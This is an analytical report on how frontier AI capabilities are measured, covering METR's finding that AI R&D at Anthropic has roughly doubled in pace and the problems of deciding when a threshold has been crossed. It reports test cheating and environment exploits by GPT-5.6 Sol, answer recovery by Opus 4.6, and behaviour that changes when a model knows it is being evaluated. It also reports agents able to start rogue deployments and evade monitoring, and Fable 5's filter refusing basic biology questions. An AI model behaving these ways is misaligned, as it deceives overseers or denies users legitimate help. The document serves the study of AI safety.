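METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

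The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees could first use it. These models matter because they may already be helping researchers build the next generation.

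| Calculation | New rate of progress divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the result could fall anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 also fits poorly with the claim of a doubling. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are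 less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the findings and notes that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class. That explanation is less likely once the unreleased models are included, because progress continued at the faster pace. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not simply finding what they had predicted.

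METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's factor of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the polls have some of the same weaknesses as the survey METR criticised in May.

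Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing which problem to work on and deciding what an unexpected result means. A model may get much better at running experiments without getting better at choosing them.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes measures of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the AECI calculation but not the rest of the case.

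Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing a better training method could contribute to the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

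Readers have to rely on METR's independence instead. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, so Anthropic has some influence over its incentives.

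### Had Anthropic observed a doubling?

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's central estimate of the acceleration was a doubling, most of which it attributed to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

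One reason to be less certain is that METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic has to use its fastest sustained period without much help from AI. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, doubling its rate from that period would give less than twice its fastest sustained rate without much AI help.

Anthropic must also compare current progress with what it would expect without AI. METR's own figures suggest the increase is less than a doubling. Suppose the company's yearly progress has risen from one unit to two. If AI supplied 80% of the extra unit, the company would have made 1.2 units without AI, so its actual progress is only about 1.7 times as much. This result is sensitive to rough estimates. If progress had tripled and AI's share were still 80%, actual progress would be about 2.1 times progress without AI.

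The published evidence makes an observed doubling of research speed plausible but does not establish it. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in August, when its public Risk Report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

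METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk but judged it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The public August report did not show how close Anthropic thought the models were to the threshold.

### Anthropic's decision in November

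Anthropic changed its public position within about a week, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Two of the statements below come from versions of its S-1, the filing US regulators require before such a sale.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| Week of 2 November | Anthropic writes in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled |
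| 9 November | Anthropic announces Mythos 5.2 and does not treat the threshold as crossed in the model's system card |
| 10 November | Anthropic says in an amended S-1 that it has met the threshold |

In the amended filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the acceleration route applies when the company observes or expects a doubling, so the company can cross the threshold before any model has produced the required acceleration.

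The system card and the amended filing conflict on whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic could consistently say that its current models had not produced an observed doubling and that it expected one soon. But the policy counted expected progress on both 9 and 10 November, and it doesn't limit the judgement to the model Anthropic is releasing. Under the published wording, if Anthropic expected a doubling when it issued the system card, it should have treated the threshold as crossed there too. Either Anthropic's judgement changed in a day or its staff applied the threshold differently in the two documents.

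Mowshowitz objected to the verdict in the system card, noting that METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times only days earlier. He accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" its readers. Given the comparisons the policy requires, METR's estimate alone does not prove that Anthropic had observed a doubling. But Anthropic did not need to have observed one, so his objection to the verdict was right. He wrote on 11 November, the day after Anthropic reversed the verdict in its filing.

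Relying on expected progress gives Anthropic more time to prepare than waiting to measure a doubling would. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence METR could not publish. The flexibility that let Anthropic declare the threshold crossed early would also let a less cautious company avoid declaring it crossed by forecasting slower progress.

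Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or other threats. It plans to examine its models systematically for dangerous behaviour and to improve its internal testing until this finds more ways around its safeguards than participants in its public reward programme do.

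Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. Developers would have to show that even top-tier states could not readily misuse or steal their models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. They would also need strong evidence that the models had no dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so assessors would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated it.

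## Why capabilities are hard to measure before release

Developers use assessments mainly to show that a model is below a threshold, so the direction of an error matters as much as its size. Understating a model's abilities can lead the developer to release a dangerous model with weak protection, while overstating them costs the developer money and reduces honest users' access.

### Saturation

METR's "time horizon" shows what happens when models become too capable for a test. Testers measure how long skilled people take to do each task in a large set of software tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion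 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they succeed at.

The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, many curves fit the results, and they reach 50% success at very different task lengths. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. In its February 2026 progress report, METR already called the larger set "nearly saturated".

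In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's ability, but could not find one. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

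A saturated test, on which a model scores near the maximum, gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer therefore can't use it to show that the model falls below a capability threshold. Saturation also hides progress, because two models near the top of a test get similar scores even if one is far more capable.

Estimates below the ceiling have problems too. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although some rest on very few attempts or on guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 16 hours could really be at 7 or 37. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Researchers can therefore be more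 confident about how fast models are improving than about whether a particular model has reached a threshold.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. A model may score badly because the prompt is clumsy, or because it lacks a tool, runs out of computing budget or refuses to answer. Each of these problems makes the model look less capable than it would be if a determined user were working with it.

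The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends testing versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, since attackers may remove or avoid those restrictions. It also says testers should match their effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. That is difficult to judge, because a state laboratory would get very different results from the same model than a criminal with a laptop would.

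Anthropic's test of genetic sequence design shows how a budget can affect the result. The company told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. It gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Those tokens cost about $50, while people with the participants' skills earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. Outside reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

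With a $50 budget, Mythos 5.1 still did better than three-quarters of the humans at design. It might have done better with more to spend, and a well-funded team trying to make a weapon would spend more. Matching the humans' budget wouldn't solve this, because such a team could also spend far more than a few hours' wages. Anthropic could repeat the test at several budgets and publish the scores. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the model's limit would still be unknown.

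Testers can also overdo elicitation. For CB-1, a model's performance under expert prompting is a poor guide, because novices like those in Zhang and colleagues' study get less out of the model than experts do.

### Contamination and cheating

Contamination occurs when the answers to a test appear in a model's training data or in the results of web searches it runs during the test. It makes the model look more capable than it is. OpenAI replaced one of its cyber tests for Astra partly for this reason.

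Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers leak from BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. Researchers discuss the test questions in papers, blog posts and software forums, so the answers gradually spread across the web that the model searches. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and recovered the protected answers.

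A developer can inflate a model's test score without having the answers. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that anyone can read descriptions of many of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. A company could train its model heavily on similar tasks, and the model's time horizon would then rise faster than its general ability. Such training needn't be dishonest, since customers pay for programming and cyber security skills.

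Contamination can also make a new model look safer than it is. Developers often argue that a model is acceptable because it scores no higher than an older one they have already judged safe. If the older model's training data included the test answers and the new model's didn't, equal scores would hide an improvement in capability.

A model can also cheat by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found more cheating than METR had detected in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

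| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding these attempts left no data for several of the long tasks METR most needed.

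METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right. But a trend is least useful for detecting a model that has jumped ahead of it, and the direct measurement that might have revealed a jump had failed.

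### Tests that take longer than the gap between models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 just under ten weeks after that. In Active Site's biology trial, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. A team that started a similar trial on the day Mythos 5.1 came out would have had less than two weeks to analyse the results before Anthropic released a stronger model.

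Even a much smaller experiment can be out of date by the time it is published. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. When METR published the result on 30 November, Anthropic had already released two more versions of Fable. Anyone who applies an old result like this to the newest model will probably underestimate how much that model helps.

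Automated tests are faster, but METR's usually take at least one or two weeks. METR runs a model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. Computers could finish these in a day, but METR also has to repair faulty tasks, repeat interrupted runs and have people check suspected cheating. It doesn't have the staff to test every important model and had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 by the summer of 2026.

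Time pressure also limits how much outside evaluators can test for themselves. For METR's September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days. METR ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This kind of review is useful, but it would be less likely than independent testing to reveal a capability that Anthropic had missed.

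Expert grading is the hardest part to speed up. Recruiting more specialists for the CB-2 exercises would make the results less dependent on who took part. But few people are qualified, and they can't review plans faster to keep up with more frequent model releases. Automated tests could take over some of the work, but Anthropic appears to have added none for CB-2 between late May and its September assessment.

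The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large human trials periodically, rather than before each release, to estimate the risk from a whole generation of models. Developers would then use quicker tests to compare each new model with the ones in the trial. This is practical, but the decision would again depend on tests that saturate.

### Behaviour under test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it might deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is the greater concern for a capability threshold because it would make a dangerous model look weak.

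Anthropic's audits suggest that evaluation awareness is increasing. Its automated reviewers found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to correct the other results.

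Two recent experiments tested whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*), Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that it was in a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The same information barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single test environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

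*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

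The two findings may be compatible. The statement given to Fable 5.2 mentioned behaviour, so it revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence. If that explains the difference, what a model thinks the testers are looking for matters more than whether it suspects a test.

Both experiments measured how models chose to act, not whether they were hiding scientific or technical ability, so they are not evidence of sandbagging on biology or cyber tests. They do show that a model's guess about a test can change its results in either direction. When a model does surprisingly badly on a dangerous task, testers therefore need to check whether it was unable to do the task, refused, or held back.

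### Gains after testing

A developer tests a model with the tools and prompts available at the time, but people keep improving both after release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible within months. A model might fail a laboratory planning task today and pass it next year with better software for searching papers and checking its work. Users can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for the details, and tests of single models don't show what the combination can do.

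Further training by people outside the company can also make a model more capable than it was when the company tested it before release. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can test it again and tighten the safeguards, but it can't withdraw published weights that people have already downloaded.

All of these changes make an old assessment understate the current risk. The Forum therefore suggests allowing for later capability gains when interpreting a result, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

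### Models in use before release

Testing a model just before release makes sense for assessing the risk of misuse by customers, who can't use the model earlier. But this is late for dangers that begin inside the company, such as theft of the model, unauthorised actions by the model and faster AI research.

Employees often use a model for real work before the public can. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during pre-release testing, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In METR's November 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.2, some observations are dated 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. Testing early gives more warning, but the developer may then change the model through further training. The Frontier Model Forum says methods for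 checking whether such changes have stayed within safe limits are not yet reliable.

METR has also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

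The risks from misaligned models don't depend on a public release, so METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for these risks than tests of one model at release. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR added that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether models are simply learning to evade monitoring. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

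### Safety buffers

A developer can allow for all these errors by responding before a model reaches the danger level. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests had to show warning signs by 100.

How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. In Anthropic's later example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a sixfold increase takes about ten months. With tests every three months, the company would have several chances to notice a problem in that time. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts about five months. A company that tested only every six months could then pass through the entire buffer between two tests.

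Anthropic had a sound reason for dropping the fixed buffer in October 2024. Nobody knew how much dangerous ability a sixfold increase would add, or whether it would add the same amount in biology as in programming. But Anthropic then asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, and outsiders mostly couldn't check that judgement, though they had been able to check the fixed number.

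Later developments strengthen the case for some kind of margin. If OpenAI had taken GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest simulated network as proof that the danger was far away, it would have been wrong within one generation of models.

But sudden jumps are also a reason not to measure the margin in effective compute. The 2023 buffer worked only if a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute already showed warning signs. If an ability appears abruptly, the smaller model may show none. A compute buffer also doesn't account for better tools that arrive after training, or for tests that have become too easy to show how close a model is to the threshold.

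A margin based on easier versions of the dangerous task would handle jumps in capability better. AISI reported Mythos Preview's partial success on its easier network four months before OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, so a developer that treated that result as a signal to prepare would have had four months to build safeguards. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow a similar principle. Such a margin is harder to set for novel biological weapons, because experts' ratings of written plans don't provide steps as clear as breaking into a weak network and then a strong one.

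## Acting when a threshold can be neither confirmed nor ruled out

A developer needs good evidence that a model is below a threshold to rule the threshold out, or above it to rule it in. Developers now often have neither, because quick tests saturate and slow ones finish after the next model is out. They still have to decide whether to keep their existing safeguards or change them.

### The zone of ambiguity

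Anthropic described this "zone of ambiguity" in February 2026, when it explained why it had rewritten its policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model posed little risk. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

The ambiguity undermined one of the purposes of having thresholds. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade governments and other companies to act too, but it found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can protect its own model because it suspects a threshold has been crossed, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor to accept the same burden on that basis.

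Anthropic had similar trouble outside biology. In the same month, it wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for every leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The decision about the threshold therefore mattered less, because the company had done much of the work that a crossing would have required.

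### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 98% of models above a threshold pass a quick test, and so do 90% of models below it. Before testing a new model, its developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it is above the threshold. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| Test result | Models above the threshold | Models below it | Chance that a model with this result is above |
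|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 294 | 630 | 294 ÷ 924, or about 32% |
| Fail | 6 | 70 | 6 ÷ 76, or about 8% |

A pass raises the chance only from 30% to 32%, because safe and dangerous models pass at nearly the same rate. A fail lowers it to 8%, but fewer than one model in twelve fails.

Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 units if the model is above the threshold. If *p* is the probability that it is above, the safeguards save 10 × *p* on average, so they are worth using when *p* is greater than 10%. The developer should therefore use them both before the test, when the probability is 30%, and after a pass, when it is 32%. Only a fail would justify going without them. A developer that waited for confirmation that the model is above the threshold would never act on this test, because even a pass leaves a 68% chance that the model is below it.

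The result depends heavily on the developer's starting estimate, so two developers who agree about a test score can disagree about whether to use the safeguards. A pass can change the decision only if that estimate was between about 9.3% and 10%. A developer who started higher already had reason to use the safeguards before the test, and one who started lower still has no such reason after a pass.

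The size of the loss and the quality of the safeguards matter just as much. If the loss were 100 units, safeguards would be worthwhile above a 1% chance, and even a failed test would not justify dropping them. If safeguards prevented only a quarter of the original loss, the chance would have to exceed 40%, so they would not be worthwhile at 32%. The calculation also treats everyone's losses alike, but the developer and its customers pay for the safeguards, while most victims of a biological attack would be other people. A company that counted only its own losses would wait for much stronger evidence.

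The least obvious assumption is that only 2% of dangerous models fail the test. If poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance raised that to 5%, a model that failed would still have about an 18% chance of being above the threshold, and the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result. The decision changes once the failure rate exceeds about 2.6%. Developers would struggle to measure such a small rate because they have few models they know to be dangerous.

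### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had decided whether the model needed them. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards both for models that reached the threshold and for models the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it, so the company had to justify using weaker ones.

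Anthropic had started preparing when it assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, one model before Claude Opus 4. It judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, but saw some improvement on its biological tests and expected later models to come close. It then decided to apply the protections to its next leading model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need several rounds of corrections to get them right. The second reason would have been a good one even if Opus 4 had turned out to be harmless, because some later model was likely to need the same protections.

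*Claude 4*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment, describes a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. People scored 25% without the model and 63% with it, a ratio of 2.53, which was close to Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and combining the extremes of those margins gives ratios from about 1.3 to 6.3. Anthropic therefore could not be confident from this result that the true ratio was under 2.8. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

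Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that he was not sure Claude Opus 4 posed a severe risk, but the company had not ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether tests of this kind reveal much about real danger. This would be a serious objection to a claim that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it is a weaker objection to a precaution, because a test that can't measure a danger also can't rule it out.

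Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might switch off the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold. Instead, the precaution became routine. By June 2026, Anthropic was writing that it would classify Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post from 2025, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Users would see no difference, because the filters are the same. But the difference is large for a government deciding whether to regulate, because a finding that a model can help novices make weapons is evidence of danger, whereas a precaution mainly shows that the developer is unsure.

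### Astra

OpenAI issued its warning about Astra on 7 August 2026, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical. Without waiting to determine whether Astra had reached that threshold, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

As with Opus 4, the monitoring procedure favors the safer option when there is doubt. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff immediately. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

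These measures used computing power and delayed work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring. On 18 August a significant amount of work on Astra was still on hold, and the company was moving safety research to the secure systems first. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Uncertainty about Astra caused only part of this delay, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face.

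OpenAI reached its verdict 25 days after the warning. If it had waited until then to act, its staff would have spent those weeks running a Critical model under the older controls, so waiting for proof would have been a mistake in this case. One success doesn't prove that such precautions are worthwhile in general, since a developer that follows the same rule will sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless.

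Anthropic has remained uncertain about known weapons for more than a year because nobody can test the path to a biological weapon as directly as OpenAI tested Astra. A precaution against cyber attacks can therefore be temporary while testers find out more, but a developer that takes one in biology should expect the burden to continue.

### Is the evidence lopsided?

It may be easier to show that a model has not crossed a threshold than to show that it has. CB-2 covers every step from designing a novel weapon to using it. Assessors need to find only one step at which the model falls short to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold, but to conclude that it has, they need evidence about nearly all the steps, and they can't ethically test the chain from end to end. Even honest assessors would therefore tend towards "not crossed", because they can describe almost any worrying result as suggestive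 but incomplete.

Part of this is arithmetic and involves no bias. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack has six steps and that a model has a 90% chance of being good enough at each, independently of the others. The chance that it is good enough at all six is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%, so assessors with strong evidence about every step should still be unsure about the whole attack. If the model can't do one essential step and the attackers have no other way to do it, the attack fails.

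Assessors introduce bias when they treat a step they couldn't test as a step the model failed. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 rested mainly on weaknesses that reviewers had seen, such as its shortage of original ideas. But Anthropic also listed among the model's limitations that the company could not check in practice whether the model's biological designs would work. That gap in the evidence would exist whether the designs were good or bad.

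There was considerable evidence in the other direction. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, even though the specialists included two world-leading experts. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model was near the border of CB-2 and might already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

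The "not crossed" verdict may still have been right. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed, from the public evidence, that the next model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected that the decision depended too much on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. With so little evidence, the verdict depends heavily on what assessors assume at the start, and the definition of CB-2 makes "not crossed" the easier assumption to defend.

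The precautionary decisions count against the stronger claim that lopsided evidence leaves dangerous models unprotected. For Opus 4, the test under Anthropic's policy was whether the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under that rule, an untested step is a reason to keep the stronger safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out the danger, and within a month it declared that the model had crossed the threshold. So assessors can confirm a crossing, at least where they can test most of the chain directly.

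Mythos 5 is a harder case because Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2 but still added wider biological safeguards to Fable 5, the public version. In September, Anthropic kept those safeguards for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's decision not to declare CB-2 crossed still affected how far it went, because it faced less pressure to meet the much stricter security it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. It was developing further protections, but for now it kept its existing ASL-3 security, which it had designed mainly against attackers other than states. The voluntary safeguards therefore covered misuse by customers much more fully than theft.

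The lopsided-evidence argument is therefore persuasive about verdicts on novel weapons, but it exaggerates the effect on safeguards. It still matters where companies can choose whether to adopt safeguards that no threshold requires. Anthropic now has more of this discretion than it used to. *Section 2*, an online summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy that since February 2026 has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk. That approach suits ambiguous evidence, but it lacks the 2025 rule's clear instruction for cases of doubt. Adding intermediate warning levels would restore some of that clarity, because companies would promise in advance how they will respond to partial evidence.

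### The cost of caution

The filters on Opus 4 covered a narrow range of harmful information. Those on Fable 5 were far broader and blocked almost all biology queries when Anthropic launched the model in June 2026. The technology news site The Verge tested the model with some basic questions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, Fable 5 would not explain what mitochondria are, what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work.

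Most people who asked such questions still got an answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the system passed blocked requests to an older model, which could usually answer them in full. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal unless they had arranged for another model to take over. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

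Anthropic had expected its broad filter to block many harmless requests. It explained that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the filters. That would have kept the model from everyone, including programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology. The filter was less disruptive than a delay for most users, though not for biologists.

On 7 August 2026 the company introduced a more precise filter. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts and retrained the filter on new examples. In its tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the older model.

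That figure understates the remaining loss, because the requests still blocked include some of the most valuable. Fable 5 continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of that research protects people from disease. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Blocking their work can therefore make people less safe as well as inconvenience a customer. Anthropic's verification programme gives life-science professionals who qualify looser safeguards, which should recover some of the benefit.

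The 85% figure also doesn't measure how much protection the new filter gives. Anthropic said it had checked that the filter would still "generally" catch harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how often the filter missed such requests. A filter can block fewer harmless questions because it has become more accurate or more lenient, and outsiders need both error rates to tell which.

Astra's safeguards cause a different kind of problem, because they can interrupt work unrelated to cyber security. Axios reports that long-running tasks are among those at risk. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action that caused the alarm and let the task continue, but in software that a business has built on the model, the task stops. If a company leaves Astra to reorganise its records overnight, a false alarm could end the job after ten minutes, and the company might not find out until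 morning.

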